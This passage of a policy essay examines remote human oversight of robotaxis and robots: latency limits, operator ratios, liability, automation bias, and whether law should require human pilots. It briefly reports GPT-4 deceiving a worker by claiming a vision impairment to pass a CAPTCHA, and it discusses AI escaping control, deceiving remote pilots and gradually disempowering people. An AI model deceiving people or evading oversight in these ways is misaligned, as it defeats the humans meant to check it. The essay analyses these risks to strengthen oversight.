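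The limit isn't absolute. Above 200 milliseconds, the station must warn the driver and display a lower maximum speed:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured delay

At 50 km/h a car travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h to cover the same distance during the delay. If the delay is still too long at that speed, the station repeats the calculation from 40 km/h, which gives 32 km/h, then about 26 km/h. Read literally, the rule slows a car with a persistently poor connection almost to a standstill.

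This is stricter than a single reduction in speed, and a sensible way to discourage driving on a bad connection. But the remote driver has to slow the car using the delayed controls. A car that keeps slowing down on a fast road can also surprise the driver behind it.

California asks companies for the average and maximum delay, and for evidence that their operations can tolerate it, but doesn't set a limit. The wording refers only to the delay between the vehicle and a remote assistant, although delay matters much more to a remote driver. It also doesn't specify whether to report the delay one-way or for the round trip, so figures from two companies may not be comparable. Asking for the delays that a company exceeds 1% and 0.01% of the time would be more informative than asking for the maximum.

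The US had no federal standard for remote operators when Senator Markey's office published its report in March 2026. Since then, the federal road-safety regulator has responded to Waymo's driving errors with recalls and an investigation. These actions can force a company to fix its cars, but they only indirectly regulate the people who advise the cars remotely.

### Legal limits on machines per person

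China's transport ministry issued guidelines in December 2023 that set a ratio of one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis. That ratio would have ruled out Pony.ai's target of 30 cars per assistant, but regulators have reportedly loosened the limit since.

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's standard rules for small drones, a person needs a waiver to pilot more than one at a time. Companies that fly hundreds of drones in light shows get such waivers. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which would put more responsibility on the company and allow one person to oversee several aircraft.

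Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle is travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company therefore can't treat its car as self-driving if it relies on a remote person to take over the driving in an emergency. A car with nobody in charge on board will need a licensed company as its operator. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

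Under the British Act's definition, a company can't claim that its software does the driving while expecting a remote employee to catch the software's mistakes within a second. The definition is less helpful for assistants who answer questions, because they don't monitor the car with a view to immediate intervention.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

Suppose a remote assistant in California tells a car that a red light is green, and the car enters the junction and hits a cyclist. Because the software was still driving, a police officer can send the company a notice of noncompliance. According to the California State Assembly paper, the notice carries no specified penalty, and it is unclear how the department would respond to one. A human driver who ran the light would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

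The cyclist could also sue the company, arguing that the assistant was careless, or that the software asked a confusing question or should have rejected the answer. Before testing on public roads, a company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, so it should be able to cover most claims. If the assistant works for a contractor, the two firms may argue about which of them pays, and this could delay the case.

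If a remote driver had been steering, the car would not have been in autonomous mode, so the notice procedure would not have applied, and the remote driver would probably have counted as the driver. The same employee could therefore take on much more personal risk by switching from advising the car to steering it. In Texas, where a Waymo passed a school bus because an agent gave it a wrong answer, the law has since 2017 treated the owner of an engaged driving system as the operator for traffic offences.

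In Germany, whoever runs the remote-driving system counts as the vehicle's keeper and is liable for accidents even without fault, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The remote driver, like any other driver, is liable unless they can show they weren't at fault. The keeper's insurance must also cover the remote driver.

### The moral crumple zone

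In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a human operator is the most visible person involved in an accident but had only limited control, the operator can take the blame. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. A remote agent using a blurred picture to answer a badly worded question would be in a similar position.

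An operator who is partly at fault can still be a moral crumple zone, taking blame that others should share. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television programme on a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators, however, criticised the company's safety culture and its poor oversight of its drivers. The driver deserved some of the blame, but it is much less obvious that one person should have faced all the criminal consequences.

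The German rules do well on damages by Elish's standard, because the keeper is liable without fault and insurance covers the driver. They do less well on punishment, because the remote driver can still personally face fines, licence points and criminal charges, and anyone with more than three points automatically becomes unfit for the job. A driver who brakes late because of a poor display could lose their livelihood, while the firm that chose the display pays a higher insurance premium.

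The German insurers' association, GDV, warned in its comments on the draft rules that responsibility for a badly designed control interface could fall on the remote driver unless the rules set minimum design standards. The final text contains many requirements for the control station. These should make it easier for a driver to show that the equipment was at fault, at least when it fails to meet one of them.

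The rules also make the remote operator the driver for as long as they control the vehicle "or have to" control it (translated). That wording sensibly covers an operator who leaves the desk, but it could also be read to cover one whose connection has just failed, who would then have a duty to steer but no way to do so.

A remote driver can't perform some of a driver's ordinary duties from a control room. Von Bodungen asks how a remote driver could put out a warning triangle after a breakdown or wait at the scene of an accident. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring a safety plan that explains how the firm will comply with traffic rules that assume a driver is present. Assigning those duties to the firm itself would be simpler.

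The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in 2023 that remote drivers shouldn't be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection. Companies would face penalties instead. It also recommended banning remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against someone in another country.

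California's notice procedure protects assistants quite well because the notices go to the company. It can't stop a company from publicly blaming an assistant or dismissing them after a crash. An assistant's best protection against that is probably a record of the question, the video and the time they had to answer. German vehicle keepers must store operating data and release it to people who need it to bring or defend a claim after an accident. A remote driver could use this data to show that the picture was late, or a victim could use it to show that the driver wasn't looking.

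### Ratios or response times

A legally required ratio of cars to remote operators is easy to check, because an inspector can count the cars and the operators on duty without trusting the company's software or records. But the right ratio depends on how often the cars need help, which can change with a software update.

In the earlier example, 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. With 13 agents on duty, more than 99% of requests would reach someone within 30 seconds. China's original ratio would have required 334 agents, each with about a minute and a half of work an hour.

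| Rule | Agents on duty | Labour per car-hour at $30 an hour | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of requests answered within 30 seconds | 13 | $0.39 | 64% |
| One agent for every three cars | 334 | $10.02 | 2.5% |

Most of the extra $9.63 pays agents to wait, although the spare capacity would help in an emergency. If every Waymo car in the San Francisco power cut had sent a question at once, and each took a minute to answer, having one agent for every three cars would have cut the longest wait from about 11 minutes to about two. On an ordinary day, agents with so little to do might lose concentration.

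Under a response-time rule, staffing adjusts as the cars change. If the cars start to need twice as much help, the company has to hire more people or run fewer cars, and if they improve, it can save money without waiting for a new law. But a company can also meet the target by rushing its agents or by having its cars request help less often. To detect this, regulators would need to know how many requests the cars send and how often the answers are wrong, which the robotaxi companies have so far refused to publish.

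Averages can also hide the worst days. If requests arrive evenly through the year, a company that answers 99% of them on time could fail to answer any on time for more than 87 hours in a row.

California's response-time rule avoids that problem because it sets no percentage, but it applies only to emergency services. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must understand the vehicle's situation. Companies must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official request. The power cut had made the need for a rule clear. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes on one call.

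The text requires that someone on the remote staff can immobilise the car or get it moved, but that doesn't have to be the person who answers the phone, and there is no deadline for clearing the road. SFMTA asked for monthly figures on how many calls companies answer within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and complained that the amended proposal didn't require them. Without these figures, regulators may learn about slow answers mainly from fire department complaints.

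California's new reports on stranded cars will leave out many long stops, because the state counts a car as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. At most about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the power cut would have met that definition, even though many of the others could have blocked a junction for several minutes.

Fixed ratios of vehicles to operators make the most sense for work that needs continuous attention. Germany is clearly right to limit each remote driver to one vehicle, and a company that relies on people to watch moving cars and catch their mistakes should probably face the same limit. For assistants who answer questions, a response-time standard is better if it covers requests from the cars as well as emergency calls.

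The rules should also test whether a company can handle a surge in requests for remote help. A regulator could require a drill in which the company handles three times the usual number of requests for an hour without leaving cars stopped in junctions. The company could pass by calling in more agents, getting its cars off the road quickly, or running a smaller fleet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can already reduce a company's fleet if it fails to operate safely, so it could do the same when a company fails the drill.

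## Whether human oversight lasts as machines improve

The German transport ministry called remote driving a "bridge technology", implying that it would be temporary. Decades of experience in other fields give mixed support to such predictions. Surgeons, undersea pilots and bomb-disposal teams still control their machines' movements themselves. Mines and ports, however, have moved many workers into supervision, in some cases without first using remote control.

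### Where direct control lasted

US regulators cleared the da Vinci surgical robot for keyhole surgery in 2000. The surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, and still controls every movement of the instruments, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*. Surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025 and have now treated over 20 million patients with the robot, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026). *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) found that the surgeon kept complete control in 86% of the surgical robots US regulators cleared between 2015 and 2023, and that only 6% could carry out whole tasks under a surgeon's supervision.

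Research on autonomous surgery is well ahead of hospital practice. In 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins University had a robot clip and cut the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders from dead pigs without human help. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals more than a year later.

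Machines already carry out parts of some operations on their own, though. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and holds the eye in place, and the laser reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) give other examples in *Surgery 4.0*, including robots that mill bone for joint implants and machines that aim radiation at brain tumours. A pacemaker acts on the heart for years with no clinician deciding anything. In most of these cases, someone can set the plan in advance. Bone, for example, keeps its shape while the robot works on it. Planning is harder for an organ like the gallbladder, which moves when a surgeon pulls on it.

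Undersea work has split in a similar way. In 1966 the US Navy used a remotely controlled vehicle to recover a lost hydrogen bomb from more than 800 metres down off Spain. Pilots still guide the arms of most heavy undersea vehicles, though some now sit in offices on land. But vehicles that steer themselves now do most seabed surveying. In 2018 the company Ocean Infinity used up to eight of them to search about 112,000 square kilometres for the missing airliner MH370. Remote control was impractical because radio hardly travels through seawater and a long cable would have slowed the vehicles down.

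The British Army introduced its Wheelbarrow bomb disposal robot in Northern Ireland in 1972. In 2017 it ordered 56 new robots whose hand controllers let operators feel some of the forces on the arm. These robots are a better version of what Goertz built in 1954, but each still needs its own skilled operator.

### Where supervision took over

Haul trucks in mines are the clearest counterexample. The Chilean company Codelco put driverless trucks into regular service at its Gabriela Mistral copper mine in 2008, and Rio Tinto began using them in Western Australia the same year. Rio Tinto's controllers supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The company estimated that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than one with a driver, at about 15% lower cost.

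Surface mines mostly went straight from drivers in the cab to self-driving software, without a main stage of remote driving in between. Some underground mines, however, combined remote control with automation. From 2004, Sandvik sold a system in which loaders drove themselves through the tunnels and a remote operator took over to fill the bucket, because each pile of broken rock is different.

A container terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless vehicles and automatic stacking cranes in 1993. People continued to operate the cranes that unload the ships, where the load swings and the ship moves. In 2015 another Rotterdam terminal moved its ship-crane operators from their cabs to a control room. Remote control therefore came to Rotterdam more than two decades after yard automation, and was used for work that had not been automated.

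Delivery robots have changed fastest. In 2019, a Kiwibot worker guided up to three robots. By December 2026, a remote worker might watch twenty or more, according to *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), an article about a robot in Seoul. Yet according to its headline, remote staff also steer the robot through every crosswalk. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.2% figure, because the remaining 0.8% of a one-kilometre route is 8 metres, barely enough to cross one narrow street. Either the routes have very few crossings, or the percentage measures something other than distance.

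### What separates the two groups

| Field | Early date | Variety of the work | Cost of an error | Who has most say over automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic surgery | 2000 | High in soft tissue, low in bone | Injury or death | Surgeons and medical regulators |
| Undersea repair | 1966 | High | Lost equipment or a spill | Navies and energy companies |
| Bomb disposal | 1972 | High, and the bomb-maker may set traps | An explosion | Armies and police |
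| Mine haul trucks | 2008 | Low | A collision, on a closed site | The mine's owner |
| Container ports | 1993 | Low in the yard, higher at the ship | Damaged cargo or an injured worker | Port companies and unions |
| Delivery robots | 2019 | Moderate | Usually a late meal | The company and the city |

Variety in the work explains much of why people still control some machines and not others. A haul truck drives the same few roads all day, and the mine can redesign those roads and keep people away from them. A bomb technician may never see the same device twice. But variety can't fully explain why surgeons still control surgical robots, because 3.1 million procedures a year should provide plenty of examples to learn from.

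The consequences of a mistake probably matter more in surgery. A surgeon has only seconds to respond to a cut artery, while a delivery robot that gets stuck can wait a minute for someone to sort it out. A company would also have to persuade a medical regulator that its software was safe for each use, whereas a mine owner mostly has to satisfy a safety inspector about a site that the public can't enter.

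Surgeons' professional standing also helps keep them in control, because they influence which robots hospitals buy, whereas truck drivers don't choose trucks. A manufacturer that wanted to replace surgeons would have to persuade them to accept the robot. Replacing them would also save little at present. Intuitive had 11,395 da Vinci systems installed by the end of March 2026, according to Intuitive (2026), which works out to five or six operations a week on each. By comparison, a haul truck that runs day and night needs at least four drivers.

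At ports, human oversight can depend heavily on labor bargaining. The machines sold in Rotterdam are also sold in the United States, but dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have a contract until 2030 that bans equipment with no human interaction. The contract followed a three-day strike in October 2024, which was partly over automation.

The claim that direct human control is a passing stage is about half right. Direct control has tended to give way to automation in moving things along a known route. It has lasted in handling things that resist, deform or explode, and in work whose practitioners can refuse to be replaced. Robots that learn from their operators' corrections may make difficult handling easier to automate, but they do not change practitioners' ability to refuse.

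### How oversight can shrink while the staff remain

Counting operators is a poor way to find out whether people still make decisions. Salvador (2026) reports in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* that the world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles, and that the services move work to other roles instead of eliminating it. But workers such as cleaners and mechanics don't oversee the driving, and even remote operators can keep their job title while making fewer of the decisions.

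One change is that people stop watching machines and only respond to requests from them, so they can't object to something a machine hasn't detected. Waymo's agents already work this way. Changing Lanes contrasts this with Tesla, which monitors its cars remotely, and with Chinese companies that can drive theirs remotely. Koopman describes the history of automated driving as a gradual weaning from human oversight, beginning with cruise control in 1948.

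Each person also tends to cover more machines. The increase from three delivery robots per person to twenty is one example, although the figures come from different companies. Human Progress notes that China's old rule of one operator for every three robotaxis was motivated by road safety and fear of job losses among millions of taxi drivers. Regulators have loosened the rule despite these concerns. A reader's comment under one of Koopman's posts repeats a webinar claim that Chinese companies had passed ten cars per supervisor. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Pony.ai's target of 30.

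Companies planned from the beginning to let the machine choose when to request help. Waymo has a family of patents on requesting help when the car's confidence is low, and Prosecution Insights' *Remote Assistance for an Autonomous Vehicle in Low Confidence Situations* traces the family back to March 2014. More recently, language models have begun to take over this choice in robots. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a language model plans the robot's actions and calls a remote operator when one of them fails, for instance when the robot drops an object and then can't find it. The operator fixes the problem and the model continues with its plan. As with robotaxis, the software doesn't call anyone about a mistake it fails to detect.

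### A model that ranks the requests

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the control room its own AI model. Each car continuously sends the model short messages containing the local map, the objects the car has detected, and the path it plans to take. The model describes the scene and assesses the plan in writing, then adds an urgency score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger. A person then decides what to do and sends any guidance through the ordinary system.

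This has an advantage over waiting for the car to request help, because a second system checks every car's plan, even when the car's own confidence is high. The messages are about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the camera pictures, so a company could check its whole fleet. In tests, the model's rate of intervention failures was 19.9% lower than that of a general-purpose model reading text descriptions of the same scenes.

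The weakness is that those small messages contain the car's interpretation of its surroundings. If the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the model in the control room will assess the plan as if the lane were open. It can catch planning errors, but it will probably miss many perception errors. The unsafe plans in the training data also came from swapping one human driving path for another, so they may not resemble the mistakes that driving software makes.

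The model took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond on one processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels 61 metres in that time. The delay is acceptable for deciding whom to look at next but too long for preventing a crash. The operator also reads the model's account before looking at the street, which invites automation bias because a fluent explanation of why all is well could be hard to question.

### Routine approval and fading skills

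A company can make approval even easier by suggesting the answer. Waymo's *User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions*, a patent application published in Europe, describes a screen that recommends an action to the remote assistant. The application doesn't show that remote assistants use such a screen or that they approve its suggestions without thinking. Waymo could test for unthinking approval by inserting wrong recommendations for stopped cars into training exercises and counting how many its remote assistants accept.

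The best recent evidence on fading skills comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% after. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who expects remote operators to take over from software they have relied on for months.

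In a 2014 simulator experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues, airline pilots kept most of their ability to fly by hand, but often struggled to keep track of where they were and what to do next when the automation was off. If remote operators are similar, they would need to practice driving and also practice making sense of a scene without the software's labels.

### When software answers the requests

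In December 2023 Waymo applied for a patent on a method that replaces the human agent with a visual language model, which is software that can answer questions about pictures. When a car meets an unexpected obstacle, it generates a question about the obstacle and sends it with some of its sensor data to a remote computer that runs the model. The car then uses the reply to decide what to do.

Prosecution Insights' *Methods and Systems for using a Visual Language Model* records that an examiner rejected the application at the first stage, partly because a person could do the same thing mentally, although the method is meant to replace a person. The examiner also relied on an older patent in which "VLM" stands for "vehicle lifecycle manager", a component that manages a car's power supply. The rejection was not final and does not show whether the method would work.

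There seems to be no public record of a robotaxi company letting such a model answer in an agent's place. The idea has advanced further in robotics. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) describes VADER, a system in which a stuck robot posts a request on a shared platform and either a person or another machine can respond. Physical Intelligence trained a second model to replace the person who coached its robot through loading an air fryer.

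Tests from 2025 gave reasons for caution about relying on AI to interpret road scenes. *Box-QAymo* found significant limitations in visual language models' answers about objects in driving scenes. Other researchers found that such models could produce convincing answers to driving questions without being given an image. AI models have improved enormously since then, so these results offer little assurance that people who answer cars' questions will keep their jobs.

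A model might well be a better remote assistant than a person. It doesn't get tired, it can answer requests from a thousand cars at once, and a company could have it check separately whether a vehicle is a school bus and whether its lights are flashing. During the San Francisco power cut, it could have cleared the backlog before a human team had finished reading the first requests. The children at the bus stop in Austin might have been safer. But no person would have had control over the car, even though it had requested and received remote assistance.

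These changes multiply each other's effects. Suppose a car meets 100 unusual situations in a month, and at first a person judges all of them. Later the car asks about only 20. Software answers 15 of those, and an agent approves the recommended answer at a glance in four of the other five, so a person really judges only one situation in 100. If the fleet has also grown twentyfold and each case takes as long as before, the company needs just as many agents to handle the five cases per car that still reach them. It could then truthfully report that it employs as many human overseers as before.

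### What might keep people involved

Companies and governments do have reasons to resist this. Each has a serious weakness.

The law can assign liability without a human operator. When an automated driving system is engaged, Texas already treats its owner as the operator for traffic offences, and a manufacturer can be sued over a pacemaker even though no one operates it. A company may still want a person whose judgement it can point to after an accident, since courts are used to asking what a reasonable person would have done. But if software causes fewer injuries than people do, liability gives the company a reason to remove the operator.

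**Public trust.** *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the driverless trucking company Bot Auto presented its use of remote assistants in the United States as a way to enhance safety. Knowing that a person is available can be comforting even if that person can't do anything, so a company could remove the person's control and still reassure the public. Trust in machines also grows with use. In September 1945, a strike by lift operators and other building workers brought much of New York's office life to a halt, but few office workers today would feel safer with an operator in the lift.

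Koopman thinks robotaxis will need people to handle rare cases throughout this decade and probably the next. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University car steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States, with people working the pedals. By Koopman's account, no car managed the remaining 2% on even one such trip until early 2026. Newer AI models may help with rare cases, but Koopman doesn't expect them to be enough on their own.

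That history is a good reason not to declare a problem solved when only most of it is, but it is less useful for predicting when the rest will be solved. AI has recently advanced much faster than most forecasters expected, and general models are getting better at making sense of unfamiliar scenes, which is the capability that matters here. A more basic objection comes from Koopman, who argues that people are mostly useful after the car has noticed the problem and made itself safe. A person on call therefore helps only once the car has done much of the hardest work.

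Firefighters need to be able to reach someone who can move a driverless car out of their way. Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis had blocked emergency crews. The new rules require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). This is probably the most durable reason to keep a staffed control room, because the request comes from emergency crews and doesn't depend on how confident the car's software is.

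Even so, the person who moves the car could be at the scene. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) considers stopped vehicles that first responders had to deal with, and argues for cars that can interact with the people around them. Telling the car to move would be quicker for a firefighter than phoning a remote operator in Michigan. The car would also need a way to tell a firefighter from a thief posing as one.

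The dockworkers' contract shows that a union that can stop work can hold back automation for years. But a union's first duty is to protect its members' jobs. Somebody pressing a button, much like the operator in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, could satisfy a contract that bans equipment "devoid of human interaction". Remote work, unlike a dock, is also easy to move to a country where the union has no members.

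The cost calculation showed that removing the last operators saves only 30 cents an hour, so a company might leave them in place. But consulting them causes delays, which are a bigger drawback than their wages. Cars and their passengers have to wait for an answer, and the stopped cars may hold up city traffic. A company may therefore keep its operators but stop consulting them.

### The case for requiring human pilots

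If these pressures are too weak, a government could require human control. The strictest rule would allow certain robots and vehicles to move only while a person is directly controlling them. California's legislature passed something close to this in 2023 and again in 2024, with bills requiring a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The bills' supporters were concerned about jobs and road safety, but a similar rule could protect against AI itself.

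Part of the argument for teleoperation is that it limits the physical power of software that escapes human control. Such software can do a great deal through computers alone, but it needs machines or people to build things, move them or injure anyone. If every powerful machine needs a pilot, a fault that affects a million robots at once can't set them all moving unless every pilot goes along with it, and some pilots would stop and ask what was going on.

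A rule like this would also limit harm without requiring anyone to understand the software. That matters because current methods of making AI safe are unreliable. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told the Prime Minister that these methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

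The other part of the argument is economic and political. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society without a sudden takeover or hostile AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work, that dependence weakens, and institutions that were never perfectly responsive have less reason to respond. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it, but the result may be impossible to reverse.

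Requiring human pilots would preserve some of that dependence. A million robots working around the clock, each with one pilot at a time, would need about 4.2 million people on 40-hour weeks, and those people could strike. Pilots of military robots could also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which autonomous robots could not be counted on to do.

How much weight this deserves depends partly on whether the theory is right. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of similar work, points out that these scenarios all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because an economy that impoverished its customers might not keep paying for data centres. But that would also be a crisis, so it gives little reason to relax.

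Requiring human operators for robots would also address only part of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They are concerned with the economy, culture and the state as a whole, and much of the labour in question is desk work, such as accounting, which the rule would not cover. The rule could even leave people doing physical work in an economy where software does all the planning, which would give them little influence worth protecting.

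### The case against

Goertz's first manipulator used steel tapes that somebody had to pull. A remotely piloted robot carries out commands it receives over a computer network, whether a person or a program sends them. Compulsory piloting would also produce more recordings for training software to send those commands.

A law could require proof that a person is at the controls. Germany already requires remote driving stations to check that the driver is there and paying attention. But a person can sit attentively at the controls while software steers, and a company under pressure to cut costs would have good reason to arrange this. The rule would offer little protection against AI without hardware to support it, such as a switch on the robot that a person nearby has to hold down. That would be secure, but needing someone nearby would remove most of the benefits of working at a distance.

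Pilots can also be deceived, since anyone who controls the picture on their screen can shape much of what they believe is happening. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after being deceived by AI-generated fakes of colleagues on a video call. Even a careful pilot could open the wrong valve if shown a false picture.

An AI often would not need to deceive people to get their help. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The worker suspected it was a robot and asked, so GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. But many people would do a harmless-looking task for pay without asking. A thousand pilots could each carry one component across a warehouse without needing to know what the components were for. Requiring pilots still makes large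 schemes harder to hide, since more people have to take part, but it protects much better against an obviously wrong order than against one that looks routine.

A country that required pilots would have to pay 4.2 million of them while competing with countries whose robots needed none. At first it might lose only some factories. If robots became important for building chips, power stations or weapons, it could lose all influence over the rules, and other countries would still have the robots it was worried about. This is a strong argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against an international agreement. However, inspectors would find it much harder to verify who is steering a robot than to count missiles.

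The most immediate objection is that waiting to adopt driverless cars may kill people. Nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and Waymo's cars have had a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. If driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving and had half the human rate of fatal crashes, each year's delay would mean about 2,000 more deaths. Waymo's record includes too few deaths to establish its rate of fatal crashes, so the true figure could be quite different, though only a very pessimistic reading of the evidence would put it at zero.

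However, that objection is about cars. Nobody has a comparable record for humanoid robots, which often failed at ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes in 2026. A robotaxi fleet, which can only drive, is also probably less dangerous in the wrong hands than the same number of machines that can open doors and use tools. A government could let cars drive themselves and still require human pilots for strong general-purpose robots, at least until the software was shown to be safe. Few people would die as a result of this requirement, and the added cost would fall on products that few people yet own.

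### What the British government asked for

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to support the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this principle during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve the public good and not be available to bad actors.

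Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself, and none of the guardrails requires a human pilot. The first would allow supervised autonomy if the supervision works, which is hard to achieve with a robotaxi. As far as is known, nobody in the control room could tell that Waymo's cars were going wrong before they drove into closed freeway lanes, and by the time anyone could step in, the cars were already among the cones.

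The second and third guardrails could therefore do more for physical machines than the word "control" suggests. Companies withheld their intervention rates from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, but an independent inspector with access to the records could see whether requests for help were falling because the cars had improved or because someone had raised the threshold for asking. The inspector could also check how many answers still came from a person.
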